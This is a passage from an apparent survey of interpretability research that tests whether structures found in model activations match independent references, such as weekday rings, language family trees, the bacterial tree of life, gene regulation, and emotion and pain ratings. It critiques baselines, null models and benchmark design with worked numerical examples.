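If a shape is spread over many features, researchers need a way to find the group without knowing the concept in advance. Engels and colleagues found the calendar rings by grouping features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together, using a model from physics. They recorded each feature as *s* = 1 when active and −1 when not, and fitted

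p(**s**) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. J_ij is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features that capture a shape should have positive J_ij with each other, and features that shatter it should have negative J_ij. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative values, which makes the group harder to find.

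The researchers compared this method with four others on nine features, the three most relevant to each of colours, weekdays and temperatures. In this small test, the J values and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that the researchers interpret as the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The known cases make that interpretation more credible, but there is no independent measure, such as a thermometer reading or colour code, to check it against.

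### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Recovering a concept is less useful if the features that represent it also carry other information. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests for this using facts about entities such as cities. Researchers run a model on Paris and on Tokyo, then take only the part of the Tokyo activations that supposedly encodes the country and copy it into the Paris run. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. One score measures how often the chosen attribute changes, and another measures how often the other attributes stay the same.

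Chaudhary and Geiger used RAVEL in 2024 to test four sets of autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2, with a city's country and continent as the attributes. The autoencoders' features generally did not separate the two attributes as well as the network's own neurons did, and none came close to distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues later used on calendar arithmetic. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is trained on the attributes it has to separate, while autoencoders are trained without labels. Country and continent are also hard to separate because a model might derive the continent from the country, in which case no dictionary could change one without the other.

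In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of test to concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and weekdays. A representation is complete if it contains all the information relevant to the concept, and exclusive if it contains nothing else. To measure both properties, the researchers draw random points from the representation, push the model's activations towards each point, and have the model answer an unrelated request. Another language model then scores the answers from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria: whether they express the concept, whether they are fluent, whether they follow the request, and how many different values of the concept appear across them.

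The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so high scores on the others can't make up for a low score on one. A representation that produced only Mondays would get 0 for variety and 0 overall. The table gives results for weekdays from three of the four models.

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| One direction, from the difference of averages | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
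| Principal components around the average | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Closed curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The autoencoders did about as well as a single direction and clearly worse than principal components, which are much simpler to compute. The curve performed best on one model, and no method consistently beat a plain request in the prompt.

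The sampling method may explain much of the autoencoders' poor result. For most of the other methods, Appapogu and colleagues drew points around the concept's average activation, but for autoencoder features they drew them around zero. Starting from the average was a large advantage. Across all six concepts in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, points scattered around the average in random directions scored 1.39, compared with 0.99 for the autoencoder. Random directions worked much less well in the three larger models, so the choice of direction matters too.

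The benchmark also measures less than the words "exclusive" and "complete" suggest. An answer gets full marks for expressing the concept if it mentions a weekday naturally, even if the intervention has also changed something unrelated, a side effect RAVEL would penalize. The variety score measures how evenly the seven days appear, not their order. A representation with the days arranged at random could score as well as one with the days in a perfect ring, so a high score doesn't show that a method has recovered the order of the days.

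## Family trees of languages and species

Nobody recorded how the common ancestor of English, Greek and Hindi split into separate languages, so linguists infer family trees from the languages that survive in speech or writing. Most of the evolutionary tree of species is also inferred. A researcher who finds either kind of tree in a model's activations is therefore comparing one inference with another. With Othello, by contrast, a researcher can replay a game and know exactly which discs are on the board.

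### Where the reference trees come from

Linguists start with words that languages rarely replace, such as those for body parts and low numbers. Sound correspondences that recur across many words are better evidence that two languages are related than a few similar words, which may be borrowed or alike by chance. For example, English words that start with "f" often match Latin words that start with "p", as in "father" and *pater*, "foot" and *pes*, and "fish" and *piscis*. These pairs are cognates, meaning that the words in each pair descend from the same ancestral word.

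Even basic vocabulary can mislead. Wientzek (2026), in *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference*, ranked concepts by how slowly their words seem to change. "Mother" and "father" ranked highest, probably because babies' babbling leads to forms like *mama* and *papa* in unrelated languages. "Horse" also ranked surprisingly high, likely in part because many South American languages borrowed the word from Spanish.

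Researchers often fit a statistical model to turn cognates into a tree. In 2023, Heggarty and colleagues did this for 161 languages in the Indo-European family, which includes most languages of Europe and northern India, using cognate judgments for 170 concepts. Each branch of their tree has a length in thousands of years. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin used this tree as their reference for language models in *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026), and they acknowledge the criticism that such methods can't distinguish borrowed words from inherited ones. Wientzek adds that experts may disagree about how to code the same evidence and may already have views about which languages are related.

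Other model studies use Glottolog, an expert classification of the world's languages. It leaves many branching points unresolved, and linguists still disagree about the subgroups of one large family in New Guinea.

A family tree also leaves out what happens after languages split. Rakshit and colleagues point out that Norwegian and Icelandic both descend from Old West Norse, while Danish descends from Old East Norse. Yet Norwegians can read Danish fairly easily and can't understand Icelandic. A model that puts Norwegian next to Danish therefore reflects the languages as people use them today rather than their ancestry.

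### Building and comparing trees

Suppose a model gives these distances between five languages. The numbers are invented, and the last column adds up each row.

| | Danish | Norwegian | Icelandic | German | Dutch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Norwegian | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 26 |
| Icelandic | 7 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 34 |
| German | 7 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
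| Dutch | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 27 |

Neighbour joining, the standard way to turn such a table into a tree, repeatedly joins the pair with the lowest value of

Q(i, j) = (m − 2) d_ij − r_i − r_j

where *m* is the number of items left, d_ij is the distance between two of them, and r_i is the total for item *i*. Danish and Norwegian are the closest pair, and their Q is 3 × 3 − 23 − 26 = −40. But German and Dutch have a Q of 3 × 5 − 30 − 27 = −42, so they join first. Subtracting the totals favours pairs that are close to each other relative to their distance from everything else. This helps when some languages have changed faster than others.

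A new node then replaces German and Dutch. Its distance from each remaining language *k* is ½(d_ik + d_jk − d_ij), which gives 4 for Danish, 5 for Norwegian and 7 for Icelandic. In the next round, Danish and Norwegian have the lowest Q, −24. Pairing Icelandic with the new node has the same Q, but with four items left, both choices give the same tree.

The Robinson–Foulds distance compares this tree with a reference tree. Cutting an inner branch of either tree splits its languages into two groups, and the distance is the number of splits that occur in only one of the two trees.

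| | Model's tree | Historical tree |
|---|---|---|
| First split | German, Dutch / the other three | German, Dutch / the other three |
| Second split | Danish, Norwegian / the other three | Norwegian, Icelandic / the other three |

The trees share the first split and disagree about the second, so the distance is 2 out of a possible 4.

In the model's tree, though, the branch lengths between any two languages add up to exactly the invented distance in the table, so the correlation between the table and the tree is 1. That correlation measures how well a tree summarizes its input, and it would be just as high if the distances had nothing to do with history.

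### Attention in a translation model

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*, built such a tree from M2M-100, a model that translates between 100 languages. They recorded the model's attention weights as it translated 3,003 English news sentences. These weights control how much the model draws on each piece of the English sentence while it writes each piece of the translation. Averaging them over the whole translation gives each English piece's share of the attention.

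For each pair of languages, they measured how far attention would have to move along the English sentence to turn one set of shares into the other:

W₂(P, Q) = √(min Σ γ_tt′ (t − t′)²)

Here γ_tt′ is the amount moved from position *t* to position *t′*, and the minimum is over all possible ways of moving it. If one language's shares match the other's but are shifted by one piece, the distance is 1. The final distance between two languages is the average over sentences and layers.

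Zhao and colleagues average over the translation so that the measure doesn't depend on how each language divides words into pieces. Averaging also discards the order of the translated words, leaving only how much the model attended to each English word. The researchers reason that the measure must pick up cognates and sound correspondences, since it matches family relationships so well. They don't test this directly, and attention could differ between languages for many other reasons, such as grammar or the quality of the translation.

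The main analysis covers 81 languages. To choose them, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the translations as accurate (1), partly correct (0.5) or incoherent (0), and kept languages whose best 2,000 sentences averaged more than 0.2. A language could therefore qualify with mostly poor translations.

Many known groups appear in the tree. The Niger-Congo languages of Africa are all in one cluster, most Indo-European languages are in another, and the Romance and Slavic languages form compact groups within it. Czech and Slovak are only 0.91 apart, and Serbian and Croatian 1.02. Belarusian is a strange exception, at 1.90 from its close relative Russian.

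Zhao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.988. Like the perfect correlation in the five-language example, it compares the distances along the tree's branches with the attention distances that produced the tree. They correctly present it as a check on how well the tree summarizes those distances, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of agreement with linguistic history. To compare the tree with history, they mainly cut it into seven clusters and examine these against known families, without a score such as the Robinson–Foulds distance.

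They also found that the tree misplaces Yiddish, a Germanic language, next to languages of the Philippines. In the original table of distances, Yiddish is closer to West Frisian (1.55) and Luxembourgish (1.61) than to any language in the Philippine languages' family (at least 1.63). The tree puts them together because Yiddish and the Philippine languages are all far from most other languages, and the totals in the formula for Q outweigh the small differences between pairs. A researcher who looked only at the tree would have blamed the model for an error that comes from the tree-building method.

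### Twelve language models against one reference

Rakshit and colleagues compared models with the Heggarty tree itself. They ran 7,500 web sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages through twelve models, including versions of BERT and Pythia. To summarize a language, they scattered random points over a sphere in activation space and recorded how the language's activations were distributed among them. They then compared each pair of distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

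They built the trees by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance. Unlike neighbour joining, this method assumes all languages have changed at the same rate. In the five-language example, it would merge Danish and Norwegian with German and Dutch before adding Icelandic, so Icelandic would appear to have split off before the other four separated from each other.

In XLM-RoBERTa, one of the better models, the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages form separate groups. The Slavic languages would too if the two Baltic languages did not split them. The most surprising error is the pairing of Greek and Welsh in three of the models, for which Rakshit and colleagues have no explanation. Neither language has close relatives in the sample, so the merging procedure may have paired them only because they were left over. The original distances could show whether this happened,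 as they did for Yiddish.

They also tested whether models with better trees are better at applying what they learn in one language to another. Across eight models, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how well distances in the model's tree matched those in the reference tree. For a stricter measure that requires exactly the right local groups, the correlation was 0.38 and not statistically significant. These results don't show that a better tree helps, because some models had trained mostly on English and others on about a hundred languages, and broad training could improve both the tree and the test results.

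In two small Pythia models, the match with the reference began to appear by step 100 of training. Rakshit and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn broad distinctions first. But a model has learned very little by then, and much of that is probably how often different pieces of text occur. A tree built from those frequencies alone would be a good baseline, as static embeddings were for the map of the world.

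### Simple baselines for language trees

Wientzek's study shows that simple comparisons can achieve a lot. He trained a small network on phonetic transcriptions of up to 210 basic words in 3,399 language varieties, without telling it which languages were related. One of his baselines was a much simpler method that counts the changes needed to turn one word into another and divides by the length. Based on spelling, turning Spanish *noche* ("night") into Portuguese *noite* takes two changes in five letters, so the distance is 0.4.

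Wientzek scored each tree against Glottolog's by taking groups of four languages and counting how often the two trees paired them differently. The learned network's tree differed from Glottolog's on 3.5% of the groups, and the counting method's tree on 4.7%. The counting method did slightly better, 0.964 against 0.955, on a separate measure of how well each tree keeps whole families together.

Both error rates are low partly because the test is easy. As Wientzek points out, most groups of four include languages from at least two families, and separating families is easier than working out the branches within one. Within families of more than 50 languages, his network's average error rises to about 12%. So a language model that separates families correctly has done something that a count of changed sounds can also do.

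Geography is another strong baseline. In *ENTROPY2VEC*, Irawan, Diandaru and colleagues (2025) trained 33 small models, each on one language, and measured how well each model predicted text in all 33 languages. The tree they built from these scores had a Robinson–Foulds distance of 17 from Glottolog. A tree built only from where the languages are spoken was closer, with a distance of 13. The models did better on a second measure, which compares how deep in the tree pairs of languages meet. Their average error was 8.6, against 11.1 for geography.

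### Language directions that change a model's answers

The studies above only read distances from models, but Kirtane and Huang (2026) also intervened on one in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. For each of 19 languages, they averaged the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's activations on text in that language and on the same text in English. They call the resulting direction a language vector.

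Directions for related languages were often close. On a scale where 0 means the same direction, Hindi and Urdu were 0.024 apart and Catalan and Galician 0.027. But Bulgarian and Greek, from different branches of Indo-European, were 0.041 apart, closer than French was to the other Romance languages (0.086). Basque and Turkish, which are unrelated, also formed a pair, and Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese, from four different families, formed a group.

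Kirtane and Huang clustered random vectors as a null model and found almost no structure. This rules out clustering alone as the source of the groups, but it doesn't show whether they come from ancestry, geography, grammar or script.

They then gave the model worked maths problems in English, followed by a new problem in another language, and added a language vector to the activations of the English examples. These are the average results for twelve languages:

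| Vector added | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The language's own | 65.9% |
| The nearest other language's | 63.6% |
| The most distant language's | 62.1% |
| Random, same length | 62.4% |

A language's own vector clearly helps, so the model responds to at least some of the information in it. The evidence that the nearest language's vector helps more than a random one is much weaker. The percentages for single languages are consistent with 84 test questions each, so the difference would be about 12 questions out of 1,008.

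The nearest vector also didn't always come from a related language. Basque's nearest was Swahili's, and Bengali's was Thai's. Of the twelve languages, only Catalan, French, Galician and Spanish had a nearest neighbour in the same branch of a family. Average accuracy for these four was 68.8% with the neighbour's vector and 67.5% with a random one, a difference of about four questions.

### Speech models and the Pacific cluster

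Using speech models removes script from the comparison. Kim, Kim and Mortensen (2026), in *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships*, studied four versions of a model that identifies which language someone is speaking. The versions cover 126, 256, 1,024 and 4,017 languages. The researchers averaged each model's final activations over recordings of 49 languages and clustered the results.

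The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match known subfamilies, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. It stayed at about 0.47 across the three smaller models, then rose to 0.74 with the largest. Only four of the 49 test languages were new to the largest model, so the improvement came mainly from training on other languages.

The largest model grouped Māori with English. Kim and colleagues repeated the clustering 1,000 times with resampled recordings, and the pair appeared every time. Māori is an Austronesian language, like Tagalog and Indonesian, and is unrelated to English. The researchers suggest that colonial contact and bilingualism explain the pairing, and they note that the sample has no other Polynesian language. Resampling tests only whether the grouping depends on particular recordings, so a stable grouping may not reflect ancestry.

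Other groups also combine languages from different families. Mandarin and Cantonese cluster with Korean and Japanese (100% of resampled trees), Iranian languages with Turkic ones (95%), and Dravidian languages of southern India with Indo-Aryan ones (96%). All three groupings are consistent with well-documented contact between the languages. Kim and colleagues report that 36 of the 37 best-supported branches match either a family or long-term contact, but accepting either kind of match makes it much easier for a branch to count as a success. For a method meant to find ancestry, the contact groups would count as errors.

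Oceanic languages are Austronesian, but they cluster with Papuan and Australian languages instead of with their relatives in the Philippines and Indonesia. In their most ambitious claim, Kim and colleagues connect this to thousands of years of contact in Melanesia and see a hint of an old link between Australia and New Guinea. The whole cluster appeared in only 57% of the resampled trees.

Differences in the recordings could also explain the cluster. The 49 languages come from two collections, and one of them, built from language documentation, consists largely of Pacific and Austroasiatic languages. Kim and colleagues answer that non-Pacific languages from the same collection, such as Jahai in Malaysia, cluster with their own families. This is good evidence against the collection explaining everything. But one of the main acoustic features that sets the cluster apart is a wider range between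 loud and quiet, which could depend on microphone placement and on whether people are telling a story or reading aloud. The researchers equalized average volume before measuring this range, but that doesn't change the range. Recordings of the same languages from a different collection would be a stronger test.

### Separating ancestry from its companions

Related languages tend to be spoken near each other, share grammar and use the same script, so a model that tracks any of these will partly reproduce the family tree. Language pairs that match on some of these factors but not others are the most informative.

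| Languages | Related? | Long contact? | Same script? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Urdu | Closely | Yes | No | Close in all three studies of text models |
| Urdu, Persian | Distantly | Yes | Yes | Further apart than Urdu and Hindi (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Finnish, Hungarian | Yes | No | Yes | Further apart than Finnish and Lithuanian (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Finnish, Lithuanian | No | Yes | Yes | Closer than Finnish and Hungarian (Zhao and colleagues) |
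| Greek, Welsh | Distantly | No | No | A pair in three models (Rakshit and colleagues) |
| Basque, Turkish | No | No | Yes | A pair (Kirtane and Huang) |
| Māori, English | No | Yes | Speech only | A pair in every resampled tree (Kim and colleagues) |

Hindi and Urdu are good evidence that script alone doesn't determine how close two languages are. They don't show that ancestry does, because they also share a grammar, a region and most of their everyday vocabulary. The Finnish examples are evidence that ancestry alone doesn't determine closeness either, since Finnish is closer to an unrelated neighbouring language than to a distant relative.

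Script still has some effect. Serbian should be closer to Slovenian than to Russian, but Zhao and colleagues found the same distance, 1.19, to both. Serbian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian but not with Slovenian. The Slavic languages written in Cyrillic also form their own group in XLM-RoBERTa.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of word order separately, leaving out related languages and those with strong historical contact. Vietnamese puts the verb between subject and object, and its average distance from languages with the same order was 1.41, compared with 1.73 from others. Xhosa showed a similar gap. Japanese, which puts the verb last, was slightly further from languages that do the same (1.87) than from others (1.77).

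A simpler explanation fits all three results. The verb-last languages include Tamil and Amharic, which are far from almost every other language, perhaps because M2M-100 translates into them badly. These two raise the average distance of the different-order group for Vietnamese and Xhosa, and of the same-order group for Japanese. Subtracting each language's average distance to all the others would test this explanation.

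Wientzek lists Bjerva and colleagues (2019) among earlier researchers who also found family relationships in language vectors, in models trained for tasks such as translation. According to Rakshit and colleagues, a 2020 study of multilingual BERT by Rama and colleagues found that family distance predicted the model's distances between 100 languages better than the other factors it tested. But the best predictor among several related ones isn't necessarily the cause. Family distance combines thousands of years of vocabulary, grammar and migration in one number, so it can predict well even if a model responds only to shared words.

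The choice of reference therefore matters more here than it did for colour, where the rival references all describe how people see. A tree of ancestry and a map of contact describe different things, so matching one can mean failing to match the other.

### The tree of life in a DNA model

Biologists build trees of species from DNA, so a DNA model receives the same kind of evidence that was used to build the reference tree. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. In 2025, Goodfire reported that Evo 2 arranges species of bacteria on a curved surface in activation space, and that distances along this surface match evolutionary distances. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes Goodfire's method and an attempt to reproduce it in four and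 a half days on one graphics processor.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take stretches of 4,000 letters covering about 5% of a species' genome.
2. Run them through Evo 2 and average the activations at layer 24 over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch.
3. Average over the stretches to get one point per species.
4. Link each point to its 27 nearest neighbours, and measure the shortest path between any two species along these links.
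5. Separately, train a projection to ten dimensions in which the angle between two species predicts their evolutionary distance.

The path in step 4 follows the curved surface. Step 5 flattens the surface, but it is fitted to the reference tree, so, like a probe, it can supply some of the geometry itself. Both studies used bacteria from a standard database that includes a reference tree, with over 2,400 species in Goodfire's study and 2,458 in the replication.

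| Distance between species in the model | Correlation, Goodfire | Correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct angle (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Trained ten-dimensional projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The replication supports the general finding but with much lower numbers. The gap in the last row is larger than it looks, because Goodfire tested its projection on groups of species left out of training, while the replication scored its projection on the training species. The replicators think their choice of species is the most likely cause. They took whatever species were in three portions of Evo 2's training data, and Goodfire may have covered the tree more evenly.

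Part of Evo 2's training data has labels inserted into the DNA, such as the name of the species' group. Their write-up also contradicts itself about whether the sequences it used contained these labels. If they did, the model could have used the labels to group species.

Goodfire's own numbers also provide little support for the curve. The angle between species has a rank correlation of 0.80 with evolutionary distance, while the path through neighbours has an ordinary correlation of 0.78. The two aren't directly comparable, since a rank correlation ignores whether a relationship is straight or bent. But the angle largely gives the order of the distances without following the surface.

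A more basic objection is that similar DNA tends to produce similar activations in any network. Suppose genomes have a million letters and one letter in a thousand changes every million years. Two species that separated a million years ago then differ in about 2,000 letters, because both lineages have changed, and two that separated ten million years ago differ in about 20,000. Counting the differences gives the evolutionary distance, and so does any set of activations that preserves similarity, including a random projection of the DNA.

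The stretches of DNA come from different parts of each genome, so Evo 2 doesn't compare matching letters, but averaging over them preserves characteristics of the whole genome. Bacteria differ in how often they use the letters G and C, how common particular short strings are, and which three-letter codes they use most for each building block of a protein. Related species tend to be alike in all of these. A fair baseline would count short strings in the same stretches, train the same kind of projection on the counts, and test it on the same held-out groups. If this baseline also reached 0.98, the correlation would no longer be evidence that Evo 2 had learned about evolution.

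The large number of pairs makes such correlations look more secure than they are. The replication's 2,458 species form about three million pairs, but as Arcadia Science (2025) explains, related species aren't independent observations, because they inherited characteristics from shared ancestors. If a sample has two distant groups of 100 species, one difference between the groups produces 10,000 pairs that agree with the tree. A measure that compares branching order, such as the Robinson–Foulds distance, would count that difference as a single split.

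Evidence from proteins suggests that learning to predict sequences doesn't automatically produce good trees. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* tested protein language models on reconstructing evolutionary relationships and found that they consistently failed, even though they predict missing parts of proteins well. A model trained directly on 3,000 evolutionary trees did 13% better at reconstruction than the next best. The bacterial genomes are a different test, and averaging over thousands of letters may reveal relationships that a single protein doesn't.

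### 141 hypotheses and five null models

How much a null model can change a result is clearest in Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, which covers genes instead of species. An AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how two models of gene activity, scGPT and Geneformer, arrange genes in their activations. The reference was a set of databases recording which genes regulate which others. The study used increasingly strict null models:

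| Null model | What it scrambles | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values of each activation number, across genes | The range of values |
| Label shuffle | Which pairs of genes count as regulating each other | The number of such pairs |
| Rewiring | Which genes are neighbours | How many neighbours each gene has |
| Matched shuffle | Labels, but only among pairs with similar joint activity and similar numbers of neighbours | The tendency of genes that are active together to be close |
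| Strictest | Uses the highest threshold from all the others | |

One hypothesis was that genes form loops in activation space. Compared with the feature shuffle, loops were significant in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for the other two datasets. Compared with rewired networks, they were not significant in any of 24 tests. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, but this result seems to suggest the opposite, since networks with reassigned neighbours had about as much loop structure as the real one.

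The feature shuffle is easy to beat because it also destroys every correlation between the activations. Almost any trained network has such correlations, so passing this test shows little about loops in particular.

The matched shuffle deals with a confound similar to geography in language trees. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to be close in activation space whether or not one regulates the other. One distance measure improved the detection of regulating pairs by 0.017, on a scale where guessing and perfect detection are 0.5 apart. After Kendiukhov controlled for joint activity, the improvement fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

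Large effects were no more likely to pass the stricter null models. Another measure improved detection in all 24 tests, by 0.079 on average, but failed them in all six combinations of tissue and data split. Adding more biological information to the strongest result raised its effect from 0.094 to 0.134, but it went from passing in every combination to passing in none. The added information was partly correlated with what the null models preserved, so the null models could reproduce more of the effect.

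Of the 141 hypotheses, about 40 gave results in the predicted direction, 27 passed their main null model, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. The surviving results come mostly from immune tissue. That may reflect how immune cells organize their genes, or only that biologists have documented gene regulation more completely in immune cells, in which case the reference is missing structure for other tissues.

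For language trees, the equivalent of the matched shuffle would swap languages only within the same region and script. A model's match with the family tree would then have to be closer than geography and spelling alone can explain. Kirtane and Huang compared their clusters with random vectors, a null model more like the feature shuffle.

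## Emotion and pain, where the known structure is partial

Researchers have more independent information for checking how a model represents emotions than for checking how it represents deception, but less than they have for months of the year. They can label the emotion in the text they give a model because they wrote the text or prompted another model to write it. Psychologists have also asked people to rate emotion words, most often for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic or agitated it is). For example, "furious" is unpleasant and high in arousal, while "serene" is pleasant and low in arousal. But neither the text labels nor the word ratings record what a model represents as it processes text, which could be a character's emotion, a state of its own, or just a certain kind of vocabulary.

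### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensive study of emotions in a language model is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes how they built a direction for each of 171 emotions:

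1. Have Claude write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories, without naming the emotion.
2. Run the stories through the model and average the activations in each one, from the 50th piece of text onwards.
3. Average these over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the average over all emotions.
4. Remove the main directions in which the activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues.

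Sofroniew and colleagues then computed the principal components of the 171 directions without using any ratings. Across the 45 emotions for which they had human ratings from a 1977 study, the first component correlated with valence and the second with arousal. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this match can't come from the labels.

Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories. As a baseline, he averaged the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to the stories' tokens before any processing.

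| Correlation with human ratings | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 27B, before processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

With only 45 emotions, the uncertainty range for Gemma's valence correlation is 0.54 to 0.85, so the two models may not differ. Much of the valence result is present in the vocabulary of the stories. Arousal is better evidence that the network computes something, since it is mostly absent from the vocabulary baseline.

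Arousal is also the less stable result. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted the directions in two smaller models, using stories written by each model. At the best layer, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.83 in every combination of model and story set. Arousal reached 0.41 to 0.45 with one set of stories and at most 0.21 with the other.

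### Twelve emotions that the stories never name

The writer is told not to name the emotion, which is meant to make the directions reflect the emotion rather than the word for it. Barenholtz points out that the other words associated with the emotion remain. In the original study's example of a "desperate" story, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Words for these events often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text.

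He tested this with static embeddings, as he had for places and dates. Anthropic did not release its stories, so he used a replication corpus of 709 usable stories about 12 emotions, which a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote from the same prompt. He represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, built a direction for each emotion in the same way as the original study, and tested the directions on topics he had not used to build them.

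His measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three stories about fear score 5, 4 and 2, and three other stories score 3, 1 and 0, the fear story scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

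The three static embeddings had average AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. They assigned 41% to 51% of stories to the right emotion out of twelve, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. Even using the vector for the emotion's name, instead of a direction built from stories, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Barenholtz also ran a test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

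Stories that never name an emotion don't rule out an explanation based on word associations. Nobody has published Claude's scores on these stories, so we can't tell how far it would beat the baseline.

### A pain direction in 25 models

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a single direction for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They count grief, humiliation and being forced to act against one's values as pain, along with physical injury. Their main dataset has 200 first-person sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe pain, and the other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, things going badly in the world, harmless bodily sensations, or nothing emotional.

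The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the main directions in which the controls vary. On held-out sentences, it separated pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model.

Barenholtz's static embeddings had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. An earlier independent review had tried simpler baselines, such as counting keywords, and concluded that the separation was not lexical because their AUCs were at most 0.73. That conclusion was premature, because a keyword list is a much weaker test of word associations than an embedding.

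The models' directions still separated pain from intense positive experiences in every case, while the static pain direction did so only weakly (0.66 to 0.71). Sentences about a thrilling moment and about agony may share a lot of vocabulary, so telling them apart probably depends more on context.

### How the comparison set changes the direction

A direction that separates pain from the controls may not be specific to pain, so Tagliabue and colleagues measured its cosine similarity with directions for other states. The similarity with fear depended on how they built the directions. It was only 0.12 at first, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, but it rose to 0.58 when they built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences.

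To see how this can happen, suppose the activations have three coordinates: one for general distress, one found only with pain and one found only with fear.

| Sentences | Distress | Pain only | Fear only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of fear and neutral | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting neutral from each gives (2, 2, 0) for pain and (2, 0, 2) for fear. Their cosine is 4/(√8 × √8), or 0.5, because they share the distress. If the control set for pain is instead half fear and half neutral, the pain direction becomes (1, 2, −1). Its dot product with the fear direction is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, so the cosine falls to 0 although the activations are the same. Subtracting controls that contained fear removed half of the distress that the two states share and pushed the pain direction away from fear.

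Tagliabue and colleagues explain this themselves and report three versions. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static embeddings:

| How the pain and fear directions were built | Language models | GloVe | Word2Vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain against all controls, fear against neutral | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Both against neutral | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Both against all controls | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

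The effect was even larger for negative emotion, where the models' cosine rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

All of these numbers are correct, because a cosine measures an angle, and the angle between two cities depends on where you measure it from. On a map, anyone can work out the correct angle from any position. For pain and fear, no independent record gives the right comparison set or the size of the overlap, so "distinct from fear" has no meaning until the researcher says what both were compared with. The choice of stimuli also matters. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an emotion's direction can shift depending on whether the model reads about the emotion or generates text in the first person.

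### Whose pain it is

Tagliabue and colleagues' best evidence that the models go beyond word associations comes from 420 short conversations. The user insults, threatens or manipulates the model in some, and describes their own grief, abuse or injury in others. The researchers read the activations just before the model replies and express the scores in standard deviations from the average conversation.

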